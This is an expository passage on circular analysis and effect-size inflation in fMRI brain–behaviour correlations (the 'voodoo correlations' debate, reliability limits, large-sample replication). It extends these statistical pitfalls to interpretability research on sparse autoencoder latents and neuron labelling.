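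| Region | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Insula | 0.88 | −0.03 |
| Posterior superior temporal sulcus | −0.07 | 0.88 |

They reported that the difference between the sexes was significant at p below 0.001. But Vul and colleagues found that the researchers had chosen the location in the insula because activity there correlated with jealousy in men, and the one in the temporal lobe because activity there correlated with jealousy in women. For each location, this selection inflated the correlation for the sex used to choose it but not for the other. Random data would produce the same pattern, since the voxel that best matches the men's scores by chance is unlikely to match the women's as well. The comparison is therefore not evidence that men and women differ in this respect, though they might.

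### Circular analysis beyond correlations

The error can affect any measurement that follows selection. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues examined all 134 fMRI papers published in 2008 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience*. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 papers (42%) and could not tell whether another 20 contained one because the methods were unclear.

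They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, because a circular analysis might be incidental to a paper's main claim or distort it only slightly. Vul and colleagues had counted something different, classifying how researchers calculated a particular kind of correlation, so comparing the two percentages cannot show whether social neuroscience was better or worse than other areas.

In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed that separate training and test data may not be enough when testing classifiers that decode brain activity. Everyone in the field already knew not to test a classifier on its training data, because with 100 voxels and 100 examples, a linear classifier can always separate two categories perfectly, even if the examples are random.

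They used scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the data to pick voxels in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, where activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanning runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the category of object and the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers.

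The researchers had already used the test runs to help choose the voxels. Any voxel that happened to behave consistently in the odd and even runs was more likely to be selected, so the two sets were no longer independent. When the researchers kept the test runs out of the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the original finding was a product of circular selection. Circular selection had also inflated accuracy for the object's category, which fell to about 75% but remained significant.

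In their second demonstration, they simulated a brain volume with a region of 100 voxels that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. They located the region by comparing A with D, using a corrected threshold that held the familywise error rate at 5%. The search found the region, but voxels at its edge were more likely to pass if noise had raised their signal in A. Correcting the selection in this way does not prevent excess false positives in a second test on the same data. When the researchers compared A with B in the selected voxels, the true difference was zero, but the test was significant at 0.05 in 20 of 100 simulations instead of the expected five.

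### Separating selection from measurement

One remedy is to choose the voxels without looking at the correlation being tested. For the study of social exclusion, Vul and colleagues recommend first finding, without using the distress scores, the voxels in each person's anterior cingulate cortex that are more active during exclusion than inclusion. The researcher then averages the activity of these voxels for each person and correlates the averages with the distress scores. This also allows the active voxels to be in a slightly different place in each brain. However, the method could miss voxels whose response varies with distress but is zero on average.

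A split-half analysis can find voxels that correlate with distress and measure the correlation in separate data. Suppose each person completed four runs of exclusion and four of a neutral condition. The researcher uses two runs of each to select the voxels and the other four runs to measure the correlation in them. Even if measurement noise helped a voxel pass in the first half, noise in the second half is as likely to lower the measured correlation as to raise it.

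Vul and colleagues give two reasons why setting aside half of such expensive data is less wasteful than it sounds. The first is that the number of people stays the same, so a study of 18 people still has 18 points in its correlation. Each point is less precise, because the noise in a person's estimated activity rises by a factor of √2, or about 41%, but losing half the people would do more damage. The other reason is that the second half of the data requires only one test, with no correction for thousands of voxels. The researcher can therefore use a fairly lenient threshold in the first half, since the conclusion depends on the second.

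Cross-validation extends the idea and wastes less data. The researcher divides the data into several parts, selects voxels using all but one part, and measures the effect in the part left out. The researcher repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the results.

The data can be divided by run or by person. Splitting by run removes bias from scanner noise, but the same people appear in both halves. If a voxel's activity happens to correlate with the scores among these 18 people but would not among another 18, the correlation can appear in both halves. In their reply, Vul and colleagues accepted that their original simulations had ignored this kind of chance correlation, and that it might be necessary to use a stricter test, which selects voxels in some people and measures them in others. That test leaves fewer people in the final correlation.

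Researchers can sometimes select and test with the same data if the two statistics are independent under the null. For example, they might select voxels with a high total response to A and B and then test the difference between A and B. The two comparisons look unrelated, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that this is not sufficient. One reason is unequal noise. If the errors in estimating the responses to A and B are independent of each other, then

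Cov(A + B, A − B) = Var(A) − Var(B)

The covariance is zero only if both estimates are equally noisy. If A had fewer trials than B, its estimate is noisier, and selecting voxels with a high total favours those where the response to A is overestimated. The difference then appears larger than it is.

### One step or two

Matthew Lieberman, a co-author of the social exclusion study, rejected Vul and colleagues' description of the method. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) argued that a whole-brain regression has only one inferential step, in which researchers test every voxel for a correlation with the behavioural score, correct for the number of tests, and report where the correlation is significant. They said the survey had asked only how researchers plotted their data afterwards, and that Vul and colleagues had mistaken this plotting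 for a second inference.

They regarded the reported correlation r as another way of writing the p-value. For a study of n people, the test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

and p follows directly from t. With 18 people, a correlation of 0.6 always gives t = 3 and a two-sided p of about 0.008. Reporting r therefore adds no further inference, and the scatterplot is there to show that outliers did not produce the result.

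Lieberman used an analogy about college grades in an interview with Jonah Lehrer, *In Defense of the Value of Social Neuroscience*. Suppose researchers want to know whether psychology courses are harder than sociology courses. If they select only students who did better in psychology and compare their grades, they will get a badly biased answer. Lieberman agreed that this would be a serious error, but said that brain researchers instead ask at which colleges psychology grades are higher, which they can answer by testing every college and listing the ones with a significant difference.

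The analogy justifies the list of colleges but not the size of the differences reported for them. A college may stand out partly because it had an unusual year, and its difference will probably be smaller the next year. Lieberman accepted that the correlations would tend to be somewhat too high. The statisticians Thomas Nichols and Jean-Baptiste Poline, who also defended existing practice, conceded the bias too.

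Vul and colleagues did not object to a properly corrected whole-brain search, though they noticed that some papers had misapplied a rule about cluster size, a separate problem with the correction itself. They disagreed with Lieberman mainly over whether researchers had treated r as a mere description. In the literature, they found researchers treating it as a measure of strength. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute (2005) compared a correlation from selected voxels with an ordinary correlation from a questionnaire. They concluded that brain activity accounted for 74% of the variation in people's accuracy at sensing their own bodies, against 16% for the questionnaire, and suggested that such methods might explain much more of human behaviour than self-reports could. Canli and colleagues (2001) also contrasted the strength of their correlations with those in behavioural research, and Kevin Ochsner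 called his results "insanely strong" in a Stanford press bulletin.

Readers are also likely to interpret r as a measure of strength. Vul and colleagues point out that few people would interpret a t value of 13.2 as an effect size, though with 11 degrees of freedom it is equivalent to a correlation of 0.97.

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager were right that a corrected whole-brain regression validly tests whether a correlation exists. Their defence does not cover papers that used r to draw a further conclusion. The comparison of 74% with 16% depends on the size of r, and the claimed difference between jealous men and women depends on comparing a selected correlation with an unselected one.

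Lieberman also thought the exact size of a correlation mattered less than its location in the brain. He told Lehrer that small effects can be important, citing a trial of aspirin against heart attacks. Aspirin explained less than 1% of the variation in outcomes, but the benefit was clear enough that the researchers stopped the trial early. Vul and colleagues replied to this kind of argument with the example of anxiety. Anxious people may breathe faster or drink more coffee, both of which affect the blood-oxygen signal, so a correlation of 0.1 between anxiety and brain activity could have many uninteresting causes. The aspirin trial is a poor comparison because its researchers controlled who took the drug, whereas imaging researchers can't assign personalities to the people they scan.

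Even researchers who are mainly interested in location need a way to tell whether two studies have found the same one. Vul and Pashler imagine one experiment that finds a cluster centred at (−12, 32, 38) and another that finds one at (−10, 30, 35). In 2012 they knew of no adequate statistical method for deciding whether the second had replicated the first, so researchers relied on their own judgement about which anatomical differences mattered.

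### The same bias in other fields

In *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition"*, the statistician Nicole Lazar (2009) described the problem as a kind of selection bias that was neither new nor peculiar to fMRI. Vul and colleagues agreed, and traced it back to Edward Cureton, who in 1950 examined how psychologists built tests by choosing the questions that best predicted an outcome such as graduating from college. Cureton selected questions that matched completely random outcomes, then checked the resulting test on the same data. The test appeared to predict the outcomes well, and he wrote that the right interpretation of any figure obtained this way was "Baloney!"

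Machine-learning researchers call this error testing on the training data. In finance, Lo and MacKinlay (1990) used the term "data snooping" for using the same data to group assets into portfolios and to test pricing theories on those portfolios. Michiels and colleagues (2005) found that lists of genes chosen to predict the course of cancer were unstable and often classified new patients no better than chance.

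Even without circular analysis, published effects are too large on average if researchers publish only significant results. This is the "file-drawer problem", and Vul and colleagues describe circular selection as the same problem within a single study, where the unreported results come from thousands of voxels instead of a few failed experiments. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* adds that researchers select stimuli, tasks and conditions that favour the effect they hope to find. Splitting the scans in half cannot correct for those choices, because they affect both halves.

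### Why "voodoo" left the title

*Perspectives on Psychological Science* accepted the article "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience" in December 2008. It spread online within weeks, and the researchers it criticised posted replies long before the journal printed it in May 2009 under a new title, "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition".

The title change was a response to complaints about tone. In *The paper formerly known as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience"*, the blogger The Neurocritic (2009) summarizes the editor's introduction and reports that the editor, Ed Diener, agreed to the change. Borck (2014), in *How to Do Voodoo with Functional Neuroimaging*, writes that the journal's editors asked for it. Diener disagreed with researchers who argued that the emailed survey had made them subjects of an experiment without their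 consent, and he left readers to judge complaints about the article's accuracy. Changing the title did not withdraw any of the statistical claims, and the article mentions the old title in its first footnote.

Vul defended the provocative language as necessary to draw attention to the problem, according to the Maclean's article *voodoo science*. In 2012 he and Pashler called the original title humorous and doubted that a neutral one would have worked as well. The original article also named the papers it surveyed, whereas Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not identify the 57 papers in their count. In *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*, the journalist Sharon Begley reports that Pashler could understand why. He thought a full-time fMRI researcher had to avoid angering colleagues, which had not much worried his own team.

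Borck writes that later research hardly changed and cites Vul and Pashler, but their impression was that circular correlations had become quite rare by 2012. They also thought that speakers usually added a warning when they mentioned one, and that cross-validation was more common. They had not counted papers, so this is weaker evidence than the original survey. They were disappointed that researchers had not reanalyzed the old data. Most of the scans still existed, but Vul and Pashler knew of only one published reanalysis.

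## False or exaggerated: how large brain–behaviour correlations are

The dispute over "voodoo correlations" mixed up the accusation that some published correlations between brain activity and personality did not exist with the accusation that they existed but were much weaker than reported. Vul and colleagues thought that many of the correlations probably reflected a real but much weaker relationship, and that a considerable number might be "entirely illusory". Lieberman complained in his interview with Lehrer that Vul had since retreated from saying that correlations did not exist to saying that they were weaker than reported.

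Circular selection exaggerates a correlation, but some correlation probably still exists if researchers corrected properly for the number of voxels they searched. So Vul and colleagues also looked for faulty corrections. The 2003 study of social exclusion, for example, accepted clusters of ten voxels at p < 0.005, which noise alone almost always produces. Its researchers put the chance of a false positive at any given voxel below one in a million. Vul and colleagues calculated that the study needed clusters of 41 voxels to keep the familywise error rate at 5%. They found the same mistake in a number of other papers, but said most of the literature had avoided it.

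### The limit set by unreliable measurements

Vul and colleagues also argued that many of the correlations were too high for the instruments that produced them. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation between people that is not noise. Researchers often estimate it by measuring the same people twice and correlating the results. Random errors leave the covariance of two measures unchanged on average, but increase the standard deviation of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so noise makes it smaller:

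observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Personality questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8. One review put the scales for the five main personality traits between 0.73 and 0.78. Reliability estimates for fMRI varied more, from 0 to 0.76 across brain areas in a finger-tapping task and from 0.23 to 0.93 in a memory task, where the average was 0.60. Vul and colleagues assumed 0.8 for questionnaires and 0.7 for scans. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the expected observed correlation would then be √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (they gave 0.74). They considered even this too high, because a perfect correlation would mean that a trait depended on a single brain region and that blood flow during one task captured everything relevant to the trait.

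Lieberman objected that a limit calculated from average reliabilities does not apply to any particular study. If groceries cost $3 on average, he told Lehrer, you can still find a $12 item. He said that the questionnaire in the exclusion study was far more reliable than the average that Vul and colleagues had used. But if the scans had a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect questionnaire would raise the limit only to √0.7, or about 0.84, still below the correlation of 0.88 that the study reported.

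The statisticians Nichols and Poline made the stronger objection that the formula describes a whole population, and the correlation in a small sample can be well above or below the population's. If the correlation in the population is 0.74, about 95% of samples of 13 people will have a correlation between 0.32 and 0.92, so a single value of 0.88 is unremarkable. In their reply, Vul and colleagues admitted they had been "too casual" about this and that the only absolute limit on a sample correlation is 1. They still thought so many high values were unlikely to come from unbiased measurements, and most of those above 0.74 had come from circular analyses.

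### Could noise alone produce a correlation of 0.8?

Vul and colleagues showed that circular selection could turn pure noise into a very high correlation, but they simulated only 10 people per experiment. Lieberman and colleagues pointed out that the surveyed studies averaged 18 people. They ran simulations with 10, 15, 18 and 20 people and counted how often a correlation of 0.8 appeared somewhere in the brain when no real effect existed. This happened in a large percentage of the simulated studies with 10 people but only a small percentage of those with 18.

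A simple calculation gives similar results. Suppose a brain scan contains 1,000 independent locations, none of which has a true correlation with a trait. The chance that at least one shows a positive correlation of 0.8 or more is 93% with 10 people, 59% with 12 and 3% with 18.

Vul and colleagues agreed that noise would rarely produce a correlation of 0.8 among 18 people. But the surveyed studies that reported correlations that high averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16. With so few people, noise could realistically explain the correlations, at least where researchers had not properly corrected for the number of voxels.

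Another criticism of the original simulation, made in slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), is that it had too many independent data points. According to the slides, smoothing leaves a real fMRI experiment with only about 10,000. Each simulated experiment had 100,000, ten times as many. The slides use a figure of 100 million for the simulation, but this makes the comparison unfair because it combines 1,000 simulated experiments.

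Lieberman also argued that if the correlations were noise, they would appear in random places. Instead, studies of empathy for pain, fear of pain and social rejection had all found them in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which surgeons sometimes damage deliberately to treat chronic pain. This is evidence that not all of these findings were false, but it is weaker where researchers searched only the region they expected, since any false positives would have appeared there too. The shared location is also little evidence of how strong the correlations were. Vul and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had reproduced the size of a circular correlation in new people, using an independently chosen region.

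### The estimate of 0.12

In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman and his co-authors estimated the exaggeration from Vul and colleagues' survey by comparing the average correlation from circular analyses with the average from the others. They concluded that circular analysis inflated correlations by about 0.12, which they considered modest.

Vul and colleagues rejected the comparison because the other correlations were probably too high as well. Researchers mostly publish significant results, and in such small samples a correlation much below 0.5 would often not have been significant. The difference between two exaggerated averages does not show how far either is from the truth. The exaggeration varies with the number of people, the number of voxels, the threshold, the noise and the true effect, so no single correction works for every study.

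Lieberman and his co-authors argued that the non-circular correlations were too low. Many researchers had chosen voxels that were consistently more active in one task than another. Activity in such voxels may vary little between people, and a narrow range of values lowers a correlation. On this argument, correcting for the narrow range would have raised the non-circular correlations by about 0.13. Vul and colleagues tested this by comparing these correlations with ones from regions chosen by anatomy alone, which should not have the problem. The difference was not significant, and its 95% confidence interval, from −0.02 to 0.06, excluded 0.13.

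Finding out how much a particular study exaggerated required reanalysing its data. In 2009, Vul and colleagues knew of one reanalysis, by Russell Poldrack and Jeanette Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 with cross-validation. Vul and colleagues described this as an overestimate by at least a factor of two. That is true of the share of variation explained, which fell from 66% to 31%, but the correlation was too high by a factor of about 1.4. The error in the correlation, about 0.25, was still much larger than 0.12.

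### How a threshold exaggerates effects in small samples

Correlations can be badly exaggerated even without circular selection. Suppose researchers scan 18 people and report only correlations with a two-sided p below 0.001. With 18 people, the test statistic must exceed 4.015, and solving the formula for t gives the smallest correlation that can pass:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2) = 4.015 / √(4.015² + 16) ≈ 0.71

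If the true correlation is 0.3, the researchers will miss it in about 98 or 99 studies out of 100. In the remaining one or two, they will report a correlation of at least 0.71, more than twice the true value. The minimum depends only on the number of people and the threshold:

| People | Smallest correlation with p < 0.05 | Smallest correlation with p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
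| 25 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, argued that selecting significant results from small samples exaggerated the published correlations more than circular selection did. He imagined researchers who define ten regions by anatomy, average all the voxels in each, and correlate the averages with behaviour in 20 people. This selection of voxels is not circular. If the true correlation is 0.4 in every region and the significance threshold is 0.005, an average of only 1.3 regions will be significant, and their mean correlation will be 0.69. The ten correlations together are unbiased, so the exaggeration appears only when researchers concentrate on the significant ones.

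Splitting the data does not remove this bias if researchers publish the estimate from the second half only when it is significant. Yarkoni therefore recommended larger samples and confidence intervals around every correlation. He also suggested that journals might stop printing correlations, since psychologists rarely reported effect sizes for other tests.

Low power also makes effects look more localised than they are. In another of Yarkoni's examples, a trait such as neuroticism has a correlation of 0.3 with activity in half the brain. Researchers who scan 20 people will probably find only a few small regions, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.80. They will then wrongly conclude that neuroticism is strongly related to activity in those regions alone.

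Two studies of the same effect show how much an estimate can shrink in a larger sample. In 2002, Jeremy Gray and Todd Braver scanned 14 people during a memory task and found correlations between −0.63 and −0.84 linking a personality trait to activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Gray and colleagues repeated the work with 53 people in 2005 and found a correlation of −0.28, which was significant and in the same direction but much weaker. Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8.

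Vul and colleagues confirmed that larger studies in their survey tended to report smaller correlations, whether or not the analysis was circular. They thought small samples and circular selection together inflated the reported correlations. Neither side knew how large the true correlations were. Yarkoni assumed they were similar in size to those in behavioural research, which rarely exceed 0.4, and thought most were unlikely to be above 0.5.

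### What thousands of scans showed

Much larger datasets later made it possible to check the size of these correlations. *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) used three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. The main one was the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study of 11,874 American children aged 9 to 10. The others were the Human Connectome Project, with 1,200 young adults, and the UK Biobank, with 35,735 people aged 40 to 69.

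Marek and colleagues analysed data from 3,928 children, after excluding those who had moved too much in the scanner. They correlated 41 measures, mainly of cognition and mental health, with cortical thickness and resting-state connectivity. Resting-state connectivity is how closely the signals of two brain regions rise and fall together when a person has no task. The median of the roughly 11 million correlations was 0.01, ignoring sign, and only the top 1% exceeded 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in other people was 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation in the behavioural measure.

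Unreliable measurement explains only part of the gap between these values and the ones published in 2009. Reliability was 0.90 for the main test of cognitive ability and 0.48 for resting-state connectivity in the ABCD study. By the formula above, the observed correlation between two such measures can be at most 0.66. Even if a correlation of 0.16 had been measured with reliabilities this low, the true value would be only about 0.24.

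Marek and colleagues also correlated 86 task contrasts from the Human Connectome Project with 39 behavioural measures, and the correlations were about as small as those from resting scans. These may be a fairer comparison for the 2009 dispute, which concerned activity during tasks. The researchers did not study every kind of trait, so their results cannot show whether a particular finding is true, such as the one about distress at being left out of a game. But a true correlation near 0.88 would be exceptionally large compared with the ones they measured.

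They then drew smaller samples from the ABCD data to imitate ordinary studies. With 25 people, close to the median sample size in neuroimaging, the 99% confidence interval extended 0.52 on either side of the true correlation. Two research teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same relationship by chance. Even with 1,000 people, half of the significant correlations were at least twice their value in the full sample. In samples below 500, only about 5% of significant correlations replicated.

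Researchers would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06 at an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, and 9,500 with a Bonferroni correction for the whole set of tests.

These results support the accusation that studies correlating a trait with single brain measures across a few dozen people exaggerate the correlations. They do not support the general claim that no correlation exists. In a sample of 3,928, a correlation of just over 0.03 is significant at the 0.05 level, and Vul and colleagues themselves suspected that few brain–behaviour correlations are exactly zero. If they are right, saying that a correlation exists is usually true but not very informative. More specific conclusions from small studies could still be false, such as which regions are involved and even whether the correlation is positive or negative.

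*The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* also supported Yarkoni's suspicion about localised effects. It simulated both strong correlations in a few places and weak ones spread across the brain, and real data from the Human Connectome Project looked much more like the weak, widespread kind.

A failed replication does not show that a correlation is zero. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* reports a failure to reproduce an earlier link between personality and brain networks. It does not conclude that no link exists, but it recommends caution about whole-brain searches.

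### Which studies need fewer people

Researchers can often predict a trait better by combining many brain measures in one model than by using any single one. When Marek and colleagues did this for crystallized intelligence, which reflects accumulated knowledge, the correlation between predicted and actual scores in new people reached 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the best single connection. But they still recommended thousands of participants, partly because their models' average correlation fell from 0.46 in the people used to train them to 0.17 in new people.

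Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, objected that performance on the training data is not a valid estimate of a model's accuracy. (Wager had also co-written the 2009 defence of social neuroscience with Lieberman.) When they used cross-validation on data from the Human Connectome Project, the exaggeration disappeared. They tested five cognitive measures and, for reference, age. With a different prediction method, samples of 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable results on five of these six characteristics.

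In a published response, Tervo-Clemmens, Marek and colleagues (2023) ran the same code on the more diverse ABCD data, testing 64 combinations of brain measures and traits. They found that 31% of the combinations replicated with 1,000 people in the training sample, 14% with 500, and none with 75. Predicting general cognitive ability from connectivity worked best and needed 200 people for training and another 200 for testing. They also warned that cross-validation can be misused. In a competition to identify autism from brain scans, models improved in cross-validation as researchers spent more time with the data, but those with the best scores did worse on data the organisers had held back.

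Both teams agreed that the required sample depends on the size of the true effect. Spisak and colleagues calculated that a model explaining 1% of the variation in a trait needs about 800 people for an 80% chance of replication, while one explaining 2% needs about 400. Moderate samples can therefore be enough for general cognitive ability, but the ABCD results give little reason to expect the same for most mental health measures. Better measurements and designs can also help. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that replicability depends on study design as well as sample size.

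Some fMRI studies need far fewer than thousands of people. Marek and colleagues limited their conclusion to ordinary differences between people, and excluded studies that follow changes within a person or deliberately cause an effect, for example with a task, a drug or brain stimulation. They found that 25 people were enough to map the average organisation of a group's brains. Differences between two tasks in the same people are also easier to detect than correlations between brain activity and a trait. With 20 people and a threshold of p < 0.001, Yarkoni calculated about a 40% chance of detecting a large difference between tasks, but only a 2.6% chance of detecting a correlation of roughly equivalent size.

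Models that predict a person's current state can also work when trained on few people. Spisak and colleagues cite a model that Wager and others trained on 20 people to recognise physical pain from brain activity. It later detected an effect of 2.3 standard deviations in data from more than 600 people in 20 other studies.

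## Searching a network for features and confirming them on the same data

Researchers who look for a concept inside a neural network can make the error illustrated by the salmon scan and the error of circular selection at once. Suppose they label 100 texts as sarcastic or not, record how active each latent of a sparse autoencoder is on each text, and pick the latent whose activity best matches the labels. They have run one test per latent, so they need to correct for multiple comparisons. If they also report how closely that latent matches the labels in those 100 texts, they have used the same data to select the latent and to measure the match.

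The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained for Gemma-2-2B have 73,728 latents. Even if none of them were related to sarcasm, the best would have a correlation of about 0.4 with the labels. A researcher who tested only that latent would get a p-value of about 0.00001. The Bonferroni threshold for 73,728 tests is about 0.0000007, so the correlation would not be significant after correction. With 10,000 texts, the best unrelated latent would have a correlation of only about 0.04, too weak to suggest that it detects sarcasm.

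The table shows the typical size of the largest chance correlation, ignoring sign. It assumes that the latents are independent and their activity is roughly normal. Real latents are off most of the time, so the figures are only a guide.

| Units searched | 100 texts | 1,000 texts | 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 73,728 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 16 million | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

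The chance correlation depends much more on the number of texts than on the number of latents. Using ten times as many texts cuts it by about two thirds, while searching 200 times as many latents raises it by less than a quarter.

Text costs much less than scanner time, so interpretability researchers can usually collect a large sample and a second one for confirmation. As when brain scans are split into two sets, the second test needs no correction for the number of latents searched in the first. On 100 new texts, an unrelated latent has about a 5% chance of a correlation beyond 0.2 in either direction.

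The new texts are a fair test only if they played no part in earlier choices, including which layer to study. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of how language models explain their own answers, divides 2,116 items into 202 for developing the method, 298 for a trial run and 1,616 for the final test. The researchers chose the layer on the development items and fixed the whole method before looking at the test items. Their software also blocks repeats of a finished test run, so nobody can keep adjusting the method until the test succeeds.

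### Correcting for the number of things searched

Some interpretability researchers were correcting for multiple comparisons before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020) studied which parts of an input, such as words or image regions, mattered to a network's prediction. They warned that choosing the parts with the largest measured effects leads to overestimates of those effects, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse.

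A network's output depends on all of its inputs, so changing any of them changes the output at least slightly. The null hypothesis that a word has no effect is therefore always false. Burns and his co-authors instead tested whether the output was surprisingly high compared with what the network would produce if something plausible but uninformative replaced the word. Their method generates K substitutes for each part of the input and calculates

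p = (1 + number of substitutes with an output at least as high) / (K + 1)

The method then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values. Generating many substitutes takes a lot of computation, so the paper also offers a faster test that uses one substitute per part. The faster test guarantees control of the false discovery rate only if the parts are independent.

An image classifier gave the correct answer a probability of 0.904 for a photograph of two impalas. Replacing the animal on the right lowered the probability to 0.307, but replacing the one on the left lowered it only to 0.898. The faster test selected the animal on the right. LIME, a popular explanation tool, selected the one on the left, even though replacing it had hardly changed the prediction.

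Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a similar correction to latents. The study used 4,096 film reviews and the 512 most active of 32,768 latents in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Selecting latents by overall activity does not use the sentiment labels, so this step was not circular. Enkhbayar then generated a synthetic copy of each latent, called a knockoff, designed to have the same correlations with the other latents but made without using the labels. A regression predicted sentiment from the latents and their knockoffs together, which gave each latent a score:

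W = size of the latent's coefficient − size of its knockoff's coefficient

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. For a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

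The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed.

Enkhbayar concluded that the other 75% were noise or spurious correlations, but the test does not show this. It checks whether a latent adds information beyond the other 511, so it can miss a latent that tracks sentiment but duplicates another one. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the latents' distribution, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution although latents are mostly zero. The regression's reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training data, so it is probably too high.

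Enkhbayar wrote that interpretability lacked principled ways to correct for large searches, but several newer studies use them. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) tested 16,384 latents of a protein model and discarded those with a false discovery rate above 0.001. It also required a minimum strength of association, which helps because a large sample can make even a trivial association statistically significant. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), Guo, Li and Chen applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure within each task and kept separate prompts for evaluation. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes using latents as a long list of hypotheses for social science, with tests designed for that many. The sparse autoencoder is trained on a separate collection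 of text, so the data under study do not shape the list.

### When new texts resemble the old ones

A pattern can hold throughout one kind of text and still mislead researchers about what a neuron represents. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found an example in BERT, an early Google language model. They read the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

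A researcher who had used only the Quora questions could have split them in half, found that the neuron responded to songs in both halves, and concluded that it represented songs. Splitting the data would have guarded against a chance result, but not against one caused by the narrow range of things people ask on Quora.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a unit's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the model's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets.

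Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. First, the datasets occupy different regions of the model's activation space, so the furthest sentences along a given direction differ between datasets. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so sentences at the far end of any direction tend to have something in common. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. They did find some directions with a consistent meaning, along which the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily in all four datasets.

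Testing on new texts also cannot show whether a network with random weights would produce the same pattern, or whether a different circuit would explain the same behaviour equally well.

### Writing and scoring labels

Researchers also usually name latents from their top examples, by having a language model read them and write a short label. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI compared ways of writing and scoring such labels. It treated each label as a prediction of which texts would activate the latent. If a latent responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the label "the word stop" is too broad because it covers texts that don't activate the latent, and "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses "stop" after "won't".

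The group studied several scoring methods:

- In simulation, a language model uses the label to predict the latent's activity at each word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.
- In detection, the model decides which of several passages activate the latent.
- In fuzzing, it decides whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activated the latent.
- In generation, it writes new passages to fit the label, and the researchers check whether they activate the latent.

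Scoring labels on new passages prevents circular selection, but a label can still score well if those passages are too similar to the ones used to write it. EleutherAI found that labels based only on a latent's top-activating examples were too narrow and did worse than labels based on examples from its whole range of activity. A test using only other top-activating examples would not reveal this weakness.

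If researchers pick the inactive passages at random, most have nothing to do with the label, so even a vague label is enough to rule them out. EleutherAI suggested using passages that activate similar latents instead, but put the results in an appendix because it had not fully accounted for latents that are active together. Testing a label by generating new passages from it depends less on the original examples. Many labels failed this test, either because they left out important context or because the model writing the passages was not good enough.

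In most of the experiments, Llama-3 70B both wrote and scored the labels, so its biases could affect both steps. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that a low score can mean either that the label is bad or that the latent has no clear meaning, and proposes measures that need no written label.

Some latents can be understood only by their effect on the output. One in EleutherAI's sample was active on a jumble of prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks, but it made words such as "her" and "she" more likely to come next. A label based only on the texts that activate it would miss this effect, however many texts the researchers collected.

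### Grading explanations against published circuits

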